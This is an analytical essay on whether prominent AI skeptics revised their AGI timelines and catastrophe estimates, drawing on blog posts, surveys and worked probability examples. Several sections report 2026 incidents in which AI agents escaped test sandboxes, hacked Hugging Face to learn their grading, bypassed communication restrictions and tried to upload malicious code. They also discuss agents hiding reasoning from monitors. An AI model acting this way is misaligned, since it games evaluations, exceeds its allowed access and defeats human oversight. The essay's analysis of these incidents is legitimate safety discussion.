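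He hypothesized that people form ideas from a small number of very efficient mental building blocks, and improve those blocks while they work on a problem. That is why someone can sleep on a problem and return to it better equipped. He said today's models cannot do this, but stressed that the idea still needed testing.

The claim about insight was already doubtful when he made it, because two months earlier OpenAI's solution to Erdős's unit distance problem had connected two distant areas of mathematics. Claude's suggestions for the Riemann proof in November are even harder to describe as narrow exceptions. Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have said publicly whether that proof changed their view of AI creativity.

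### When agents escaped their limits

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments are more directly relevant to the safety argument. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

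Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded on 14 September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which at more than 13,000 words is their longest work on safety since the original essay. They observe that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. They present their position as a middle ground between those researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

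The incidents partly support their framework. The agents did harm only because the system around them let them reach the internet, and better containment could have stopped them whatever their goals. But the incidents also weaken the claim that control isn't particularly hard, because one of the world's best-funded AI companies failed to control its own models.

Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the cause. Control of AI could improve in the same way if the early failures are small enough to recover from and visible enough to study. People who worry about hidden reasoning doubt that the failures will be visible, because an agent that has learned to wait until nobody is monitoring it might not leave the kind of evidence that an attack on a website does.

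### Brooks and his dated predictions

Brooks has kept the most systematic public record of any skeptic discussed here. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and founded several robot companies, including iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel, and he has reviewed them every New Year's Day since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) was his seventh update.

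He gave each event an earliest date, a latest date or both, or else wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 1 January 2050. As the dates pass, he colours them to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. These are some of the predictions about AI and robots:

| Event | Date Brooks gave in 2018 |
|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 |
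| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | After 2050 |

In January 2024 Brooks decided that the "next big thing" was LLMs, and that it had arrived in 2023. He had predicted the date correctly, but he admitted that a year earlier he had expected the technology to be neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and which Marcus has long favoured.

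Brooks scores his predictions honestly, but the method favors him more than it appears to. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2048 can be wrong only if it happens sooner, so it passes every review before then as long as the event hasn't happened. His record is good evidence that robots and driverless cars take longer to reach the public than their makers promise, but much weaker evidence about language models, which his 2018 list did not mention.

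In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) discusses what surprised him and what he missed eight years before. He also includes five new predictions that run to 1 January 2036, first published in spring 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. One is that robots in actual use will still be far less dexterous than human hands in 2036, and that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be close to people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. This resembles LeCun's argument about robots, but Brooks gives a date. Another is that the success of self-driving cars in the United States will depend on how often a human has to intervene.

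Brooks expects that deploying LLMs well will depend on models that can explain which data led to an output, and that developers will surround LLMs with mechanisms to keep them boxed in. He sets no limit in this prediction on what LLMs can do. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him about the mechanisms, and the rogue agents of 2026 suggest that he was right to expect a contest over them. His prediction about explanations looks doubtful so far, because programmers have widely adopted coding agents that don't provide them.

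In mid-2026 Brooks retired the 2018 tables. He explained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dated events were left and that many things had gone differently from what everyone expected. He will continue the yearly updates using the five newer predictions, which he calls "directional". The change is understandable, but it makes his views on language models harder to score, because a claim that something will be "key" has no date to check it against.

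### What the adoption figures show

Companies seem to be changing slowly. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

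Use by individuals has grown much faster. Four years after ChatGPT's release, more than a billion people use AI. Agents are also spreading quickly. CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such totals measure access, which is only the beginning of adoption. In their 2025 guide, they noted that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They also cited a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

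The profit figure is their best evidence, but a survey of profits could miss a real change in the economy. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower their prices, and customers will gain while profits stay the same. The 37% is also the share of companies that report any effect at all, so the typical effect could have grown while the share stayed flat.

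These numbers fit a slow transition better than a sudden one, and they are evidence against the expectation that strong models would change most companies almost as soon as they were available. They can't confirm that the transition will take decades, because after four years, a technology that needs ten years to transform an economy might look much like one that needs thirty.

### AI that improves AI

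The argument that adoption will be slow is weakest when an AI company uses its own models. A laboratory that automates its research does not have to persuade hospitals or wait for new laws. Its staff already know the tools and can start using a better model the day it is finished. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks that its staff give them. Progress inside a few laboratories could therefore become very fast while most businesses were still learning to use the previous generation of models, and it might produce a system whose effects did not depend on how quickly those businesses adopted it.

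The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes such a process, makes a related case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper disputes both that progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed.

Narayanan replied in his July keynote that people are confusing four different things: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. He takes seriously companies' claims that they are close to self-improvement, and he thinks it is achievable in the lab. But he expects the early versions to improve qualities a machine can check, such as speed and efficiency, and not creativity. Recent models' poor scores at judging research proposals are consistent with this.

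His other reply is that the remaining limits are outside the machine. New medicines need clinical trials with thousands of patients, which can take 10 to 15 years no matter how intelligent the designer is. No intelligence could predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny disturbances grow until they make any forecast useless. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have limits like these, and that people are already near them. He also expects people to become more capable as AI does, because they can use it as a tool.

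This argument works well against the claim that self-improving AI would cure cancer within months, but it is much weaker against worries about safety, because the most dangerous uses of AI often face the fewest outside limits. Breaking into a computer, for example, doesn't require anything like a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point about human attackers, and it applies equally to an AI system acting on its own. Their case for low risk then depends on whether control and resilience can keep up with a rapidly improving system, since slow adoption elsewhere would not help.

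They acknowledged in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and said this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. This concession is larger than it seems because several leading companies now describe self-improvement as their goal.

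## Did the individuals' risk estimates move?

Someone who brings forward their forecast of human-level AI by decades need not become more afraid of it. An estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely it is that somebody builds very capable AI by a given date. It also depends on the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe once such AI exists. Roughly,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \approx P(\text{capable AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{capable AI})$$

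Imagine two researchers who both thought in 2023 that very capable AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, and who both raised this to 60% by 2026. They disagree only about the conditional risk:

| Conditional risk | Total when capable AI is 10% likely | Total when capable AI is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.006% |

Both totals rise sixfold, but the second researcher's is only about 1 in 17,000. She could completely change her mind about reasoning models and still have no new reason to support a law or a treaty.

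If the first researcher's total stays at 0.5%, his conditional risk must have fallen from 5% to about 0.8%. He may have good reason to be more confident that AI can be controlled, such as better ways to monitor AI agents, or he may not have redone the calculation. Another person's estimate may be unchanged because doubts about capability never kept it low.

How much a risk estimate should move also depends on the period it covers. If a researcher moves her expected date for AGI from 2060 to 2035, her estimate of catastrophe by 2040 should rise a lot. Her estimate of catastrophe by 2200 should hardly change, because she already expected AGI long before then. But if she also thinks an earlier arrival leaves less time to make AI safe, her estimate of the risk given AGI should rise as well.

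People often call the total p(doom), short for the probability of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put his figure between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is reporting a gut feeling. A change from 2% to 3% therefore means little by itself, and people's reasons for their estimates are more informative.

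### Before and after

| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Number, by 2024: under 0.01%, as others list it | Verbal, October 2026: not worried "at all" about extinction |
| Marcus | Verbal, 2023: not very worried about extinction soon | Number, July 2025: "maybe 3%". Verbal, September 2026: AI will not kill everyone by 2030 |
| Mitchell | Verbal, 2023: no AI that could pose the threat in the foreseeable future | Not established |
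| Narayanan and Kapoor | Verbal, April 2025: catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative risk | Verbal, September 2026: a middle position on the rogue agents |
| Chollet | Not established | Not established |
| Kambhampati | Not established | Not established |
| Karpathy | Not established | Not established |
| Aaronson | Number, March 2023: about 2% | Verbal, September 2026: the skeptics' old warning signs have arrived |

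"Not established" leaves open whether the person has a risk estimate, whether they have given it, and whether it has changed. Chollet's shorter timeline and Karpathy's new opinion of coding agents don't reveal their estimates, because each is compatible with a conditional risk of 0.01% or of 50%.

### LeCun's estimate barely depends on capability

Lists of p(doom) figures have put LeCun's at under 0.01% since at least 2024, with a note that he thinks doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The figure seems to be someone's loose conversion of that remark into a number. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century. Taken literally, the comparison implies a risk of at most 0.0001% per century, a hundredth of the listed figure.

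In October 2024, a month after o1 came out, the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. He called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. In September 2026, Axios quoted him as saying that any figure was a wild guess, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Nuclear war is much more likely than a giant asteroid strike, so this comparison sets a far higher ceiling on the risk than his asteroid comparison did. That doesn't show that his estimate rose, because both times he said only that the risk was lower than that of another disaster.

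In the headline of Forlini's October 2026 interview, LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, but in the article he uses those words about the year's incidents with rogue AI agents. When asked about extinction, he said he was not worried "at all". That is a verbal judgement, so it would be wrong to record it as a fall from 0.01% to zero.

LeCun's reason is that he thinks the risk would be low even if very capable AI arrived. Marcus's 2023 essay *p(doom)* describes LeCun's argument that the most intelligent party does not always dominate. People can employ staff smarter than themselves, and LeCun expects to design AI that works like a brilliant assistant with no wish to take over, so humans would continue to set the agenda. On this view, it makes little difference whether human-level AI is 5 or 50 years away. If the risk from very capable AI, once it exists, is 0.01%, the total risk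 would be 0.01% even if its arrival were certain.

Marcus objected that LeCun's argument is circular. Everyone wants AI that is clever and obedient, but LeCun assumed that people can build it, which is the point in dispute. LeCun is right that intelligence does not automatically bring a desire for power, but Marcus's objection is a good reason to doubt LeCun's level of confidence. A conditional risk of 0.01% requires 99.99% confidence that nobody's very capable AI will cause a catastrophe. LeCun's distinction between intelligence and dominance can't justify that much confidence by itself, because companies other than his own will also build such systems.

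### What raised Marcus's figure

In June 2023 Marcus told AFP that the existential threats might be "overblown", according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). In his essay from that year, he argued that humans are resourceful and live all over the planet, noted that Covid killed about one person in a thousand, and doubted that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. These reasons have little to do with language models' inability to reason.

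He was just as critical of people who ridiculed the question. He saw no solid argument that the risk was zero, and he warned that failing to imagine a disaster is poor evidence that it can't happen. He also pointed out that being unable to estimate a probability doesn't lower it.

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, who thinks doom is likely, on the podcast episode *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (Doom Debates, 2025). Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recalled that outright doom had seemed "vanishingly unlikely" to him at the time of the debate, and wrote that he had since raised his estimate to "maybe 3%".

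Marcus changed his risk estimate because of Elon Musk, not because reasoning models had been improving for ten months. On 9 July 2025 Musk's company xAI had unveiled its Grok 4 model. At the launch Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Grok had also produced antisemitic and sexually violent text, which xAI struggled to stop. Considering this alongside Musk's political influence, military contracts and plan to build billions of robots, Marcus feared that a reckless and powerful person might spread a badly controlled AI across the world.

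The AI in this scenario would be "massively empowered (not necessarily very smart)". Marcus wrote that Grok was a long way from AGI and hardly clever enough to plan world domination. The simple multiplication above therefore leaves out most of what worried him, and his estimate needs a second term for catastrophes that don't require very capable AI. Writing $C$ for the arrival of such AI and $D$ for catastrophe,

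$$P(D) = P(C)\,P(D \mid C) + \big(1-P(C)\big)\,P(D \mid \text{not } C)$$

Marcus did not split up his 3%. If, for example, he gave very capable AI a 5% chance of arriving in the relevant period, and a 5% risk if it did arrive, it would account for only 0.25 percentage points of his estimate. The remaining 2.75 points would have to come from less capable systems that had been put in charge of too much.

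His 3% looks high given the qualifications in the same post. He put the chance of Musk getting a billion robots into the world by 2030 near zero, and the chance for the decade after not much higher. He also noted that Musk's political influence was shrinking, and he was still "betting on Team Human". He gave the figure after a few days of alarming news, and it is probably a better guide to which way his opinion had moved than to how far.

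By September 2026, Marcus was arguing against a more specific fear, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had written that people at such companies earnestly believe this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that they were sincere but thought they knew much less about how wars and societies work than about machine learning.

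Marcus accepted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will presumably exist eventually. But he argued that even if such machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, anyone predicting extinction would still have to explain how every human would die. He found the explanation in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unconvincing.

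This is in some tension with his 2023 warning against relying on a lack of imagination. People can't be expected to predict the plan of something much cleverer than they are, so an unconvincing scenario in a book is only modest evidence that no convincing one exists. The argument is stronger over a short period, because killing everyone within four years would take physical means that today's AI systems don't control, and somebody should be able to say where those would come from.

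The risk of extinction by 2030 is a different quantity from "maybe 3%" with no stated date, so the September post doesn't show that Marcus reversed his increase. In both posts, he is more afraid of people with too much power over AI than of the AI itself.

### Where capability should have mattered most

Mitchell's earlier position was the most open to challenge from the progress of the past two years. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. *Munk AI debate*, a critical summary, paraphrases her as arguing that LLMs had fundamental limitations, that LeCun's research programme would fail too, and that dangerous AI would "absolutely not happen in the foreseeable future". LeCun thought that other kinds of machine learning, including his own, could produce it.

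If the forecast, which is the first factor in the multiplication, is close to zero, the total is also close to zero, whatever the conditional risk. This is a strong argument for low risk as long as the forecast holds. If the forecast changes, someone who relied on the argument would need either a new reason to think the risk is low or a higher estimate.

The summary's writer complained that all four debaters kept returning to timelines, although the motion was about whether a threat existed. He wrote that if astronomers found a meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. The comparison fits the motion's wording, but it is less useful as a guide to what people should do now, because a century gives them time to learn things about AI that they cannot learn today.

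Mitchell was surprised in 2026 by how capable language models had become, but we can't infer from this what she now thinks of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor, at the other extreme, base their case for low risk on people's ability to contain and monitor AI, so a more capable model weakens that case only if it is also harder to contain. They give no numerical probability of catastrophe, so outsiders can't detect a small change in their view.

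### How Aaronson changed his mind

Aaronson, by contrast, gave a number early, explained it at length and later said he had been wrong. In March 2023 he was spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, and friends who feared AI kept asking why he seemed so calm. In reply, he wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he put the chance of the generative AI race playing "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity" at about 2%.

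Aaronson's 2% estimate was narrower than most p(doom) figures because it covered only cases in which the AI race was a central cause and people died out. He thought an existential catastrophe of some kind in the coming century was much more likely than 2%, even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He expected AI to be involved in any such disaster because it would be involved in everything.

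Some readers had already attributed a 2% estimate to him for the wrong reason. In an earlier post he had said that his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 0.02. He estimated the risk itself only later, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him to justify the 2% as though it were his estimate.

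Doubts about capability had little to do with his calm. He began the 2023 post by criticising colleagues who kept announcing what AI would never do. His reasons were about how a very capable AI would behave:

- AI might transform civilisation as a set of tools and services that can no more plot against people than a search bar can. Safety work would then resemble aviation safety or cybersecurity.
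- He rejected the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, he argued, and he offered a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" as the most he could accept.
- ChatGPT did not seem to pursue a single goal, and future systems might have partial or changeable goals too.

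He also gave what he called an emotional answer. Other children had bullied him for being clever, and the demand to fear an alien mind for the same reason reminded him of them. He wrote that the AI hadn't "lifted a finger against me or anyone else".

The second argument is the weakest of these. People are born with a capacity for sympathy that education can build on, and nobody knows whether training gives a machine anything similar. Aaronson conceded that a superintelligence could master moral philosophy and never question its own aims, and denied only that this would happen easily. That is a reason to lower an estimate, but hardly enough to settle on 2%. He also thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

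In February 2026, Aaronson invited the public to the University of Texas at Austin to hear Soares discuss the extinction argument. That summer, AI agents began to escape from their test environments. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, a post from 7 August 2026, that people had ridiculed the rationalists (the community around Yudkowsky) for predicting exactly this. He didn't know whether 2026 would be the last year that people would be alive, but he doubted it.

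Aaronson went much further in his September post, in which he judged that the old skeptics' warning signs had now appeared. He summed up his current position as a scream, written as a long row of capital As. He thought the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, had already begun but was "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still had to unload the dishwasher. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes, that he had been wrong, and that he would ask himself every day why.

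In the post, he gives no new probability and doesn't say which of the 2023 arguments he has given up. He still saw "enormous uncertainty" about the future, and agreeing with Yudkowsky about what the greatest challenge is does not commit him to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster. His verbal judgement of the risk has clearly risen, but the post doesn't show by how much.

Better capabilities probably can't explain all of the change. If in 2023 he thought very capable AI had a 50% chance of arriving in the period he had in mind, his 2% estimate implied a risk of about 4% if it did arrive. Becoming certain that it would arrive would then have raised his total only to about 4%. The 50% is only an illustration, but he was so impressed by AI in 2023 that a much lower figure seems unlikely. If his estimate is now well above 4%, he must also have changed his mind about how dangerous such a system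 would be.

Both warning signs contribute to that. A solution to a Millennium Prize problem is evidence that very capable AI is near. Agents that break out of containment are evidence about how capable AI behaves. They undermine his remark that it had never lifted a finger against anyone, and they weaken the comparison with a search bar.

Aaronson's later posts turned to what people should do. In October, he said in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians and computer scientists should press AI companies to pace their progress, work out alignment and prevent "a catastrophe for our whole civilization". By then he had started a course on the theory of AI alignment at his university.

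In November, Aaronson mentioned that many of the smartest people he knew expected recursive self-improvement, and the end of the known world, within 12 to 18 months. He was reporting their expectations as part of a joke about a leak in his house, so the remark shouldn't be listed as his own forecast.

### Two readings of the same incidents

LeCun and Aaronson agree on more of the facts about the escaped agents of 2026 than their conclusions suggest. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do. He said the sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from the outside world, were "leaky and horribly designed". He blamed poor human oversight and called the incidents "totally preventable". In August, Aaronson also observed that the agents had broken into servers to cheat on tests that people had set them, not to pursue strange goals of their own. He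 took some comfort from this and from the fact that nobody had died.

They disagree about whether an ordinary goal makes the behaviour reassuring. LeCun accurately describes the agents' goal, which was to do well on a test, but leaves out that they broke into another organisation's computers without being asked to. Researchers who worry about AI have long warned that a system might do serious harm while following a harmless-sounding instruction, so the lack of a strange goal is only weak evidence against their view.

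Bayes' rule gives a way to compare the readings. Let $D$ be a catastrophe, given that very capable AI exists, and $E$ the fact that the incidents happened. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{1-P(D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{1-P(D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{no } D)}$$

The last fraction measures how much more likely such incidents are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one where people keep control. If careless engineers would have built leaky sandboxes in either world, the fraction is 1 and the incidents change nothing, which is close to LeCun's view. If early escapes are a typical sign of systems that people will fail to control, it is larger:

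| Conditional risk before | Equally likely in both worlds | 3 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

Someone who starts at 0.01% and accepts the most alarming reading in the table still ends up at 0.1%. Most of the gap between LeCun's estimate and a worried researcher's existed before the incidents, so arguing about what the incidents mean is unlikely to close it.

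LeCun's explanation can also support the opposite conclusion. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, citing it as one of the main reasons AI might cause "great harm to the world". Even if the failure was preventable, laboratories that lack this understanding may not prevent the next one.

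Future incidents could show which of the two readings is right. If companies fix their sandboxes and the escapes stop even as models improve, LeCun will have been right that the cause was ordinary bad engineering. If more capable agents keep escaping from environments that competent security engineers have checked, his explanation will no longer be enough.

### What a signature shows

If someone in the table above had signed a public statement about AI, the signature would not fill in a missing number. This applies to the October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It also applies to the statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

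A person can believe that a company behaves unsafely, or hypocritically, without believing that it will end the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker is an example. The Next Web listed him among the signers of the November statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Six weeks earlier, Alexander (2026) had written in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker described his contribution to the debate as reasonable arguments that AI might not be so dangerous after all. Five days after the statement came out, Pinker (2026) wrote about the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

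The October 2025 statement deals more directly with catastrophe, but signing it still shows only that someone thinks a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In an email that Marcus quoted in 2023, the researcher Aryeh Englander explained that risk estimates matter for policy because a higher risk justifies larger sacrifices. Someone who expects little good from superintelligence might support a ban at a risk of 0.1%, while someone who expects it to cure most diseases might refuse at 5%. In 2023 Aaronson wanted research to go ahead despite his 2% estimate, partly because he thought the benefits could be just as great.

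The mathematician Timothy Gowers has acted without settling on a risk estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Until recently he had worried more about climate change. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That figure depends on the size of the reduction and would be the same whether the starting risk were 1% or 50%.

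### Did concern move to nearer harms?

Marcus already cared more about nearer harms before reasoning models existed. In his 2023 essay, he thought extinction was much less likely than catastrophe, which he defined as an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. In one scenario he imagined, criminals bet against the stock market and then use AI to shut down the American power grid, the United States wrongly blames Russia, and a war begins. He was also more afraid of mediocre AI in the wrong job, such as planning military strategy, than of AI clever enough to catch its own mistakes.

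His emphasis has since moved from criminals to powerful people and companies. In 2025 he was writing about Musk. By September 2026 he was arguing that warnings of doom had helped OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions, and that the resulting concentration of power was highly dangerous. His claim about fundraising is hard to test, because investors had other reasons to fund systems that write software and prove theorems.

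In his September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that the model appeared harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it also seemed easier to align. He doubted the world was ready for whatever new risks it brought. This is the clearest case of a more capable model making him more concerned, but he did not change his 3% risk estimate in that post.

When LeCun complains about nearer harms, he mostly means harm done by the warnings themselves. In May he said that predictions of mass unemployment were making high-school students depressed (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). In October he told Forlini that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and damage their own industry. Narayanan and Kapoor's attention to misuse in 2026 continues an argument they were making before o1.

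Harms short of extinction can still be serious for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely. Suppose someone gives extinction a probability of 0.01% and gives 5% to a disaster that kills one person in a hundred. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 820,000 from extinction and 4.1 million from the smaller disaster. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent could reverse the order. But counting only people alive now, this person has good reason to spend more effort on power grids, weapons and fraud than on superintelligence, and expecting AGI sooner would not by itself change that.

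## What surveys and forecasting panels show

Chollet, Marcus and the others are well known partly because they argue in public, so their changes of mind may not resemble those of other researchers. Surveys reach thousands of people who haven't written publicly about AGI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked machine learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its surveys are the best source for detecting a change across the field.

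### Earlier dates, unchanged risk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares two waves of the survey. The summer 2022 wave had responses from 738 researchers who had recently published at either of two leading conferences. For the October 2023 wave, the team widened the pool to six publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people, paid participants, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

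*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked respondents when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate group forecast when machines could take over every occupation. An earlier version of the paper gives the averages for the extinction questions.

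| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if high-level machine intelligence exists | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
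| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes this | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |

The first date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two later waves. Researchers' expectations had therefore shifted sharply well before the release of o1, the first reasoning model.

The forecast dates are less trustworthy than the change in them. When the team gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, the 50% date was 17 years away. When it gave them years and asked for probabilities, the date was 34 years away. This difference in wording affected the date more than everything that happened in AI between the two waves. Respondents also expected the automation of every occupation to come about 70 years after machines could do every task, although the two events sound almost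 the same.

The median risk figures did not change, but the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so expecting it to arrive sooner need not change their estimates of the risk.

The extinction questions did not include that assumption, but two of them had no deadline, so expecting AI sooner gave people little reason to change their answers. The team asked some people about extinction within the next 100 years, where the arrival date of AI matters more, but only in 2023 (the median was 5%). The 2022 average for the general extinction question comes from just 149 people, so with sampling error alone, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about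 four.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that questions framed like this encourage the worry they are supposed to measure. Worried people may also be more likely to reply. AI Impacts has a good answer to this second objection. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This doesn't settle the first objection, because people who have barely considered a question may be the most easily influenced by its wording.

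AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024. In late October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since. Its series therefore has no published figures from after o1, when they would be most useful.

### Three later surveys

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Since then AI systems have mastered three generations of ARC puzzles and settled several famous problems in mathematics. These results don't show that the majority was wrong, because no system yet has the full range of human abilities and developers have done much more than scale up the methods of early 2025.

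The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, because by March 2025 it could have included the reinforcement learning behind o1 and o3. Progress in reasoning models counts more against the answers of respondents who meant to include it than against those of respondents who were thinking only of bigger models trained on more text. The panel does not appear to have asked again, so nobody knows how many of the 475 would now answer differently.

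O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" They received over 4,000 responses, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and believe theirs is the largest survey of the field. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts, which runs what is in effect a rival survey, points out that only 4% of the people the London team contacted replied.

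The London result is compatible with a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction. A researcher can hold that estimate and still name misinformation as her main worry, because she sees misinformation every day. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents said that AI-generated falsehoods deserved substantial or extreme concern.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, only 35% chose a slower one, and 39% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted, but AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option. Wanting a slower pace, like signing an open letter, is also not an estimate of risk.

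### When the respondents change

Successive surveys can show a change of opinion when only the mix of respondents has changed. Suppose one survey reaches 60 university researchers who expect human-level AI in 2070 and 40 company researchers who expect it in 2040. The median forecast is 2070. If the next survey reaches 40 university researchers and 60 company researchers, and each group's forecast is unchanged, the median drops to 2040.

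Differences between groups can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered a question about extinction or severe disempowerment, adapted from one AI Impacts had asked AI researchers. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend an event about AI and extinction. Treating the two figures as successive waves of one survey would therefore probably overstate any change in opinion.

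The move from 2060 to 2047 is unlikely to be an illusion of this kind. Grace and colleagues found that people from the four added venues gave answers similar to those from the original two. AI Impacts also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and that those in this group who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher risk estimates. Respondents in a representative sample might therefore have been slightly more worried.

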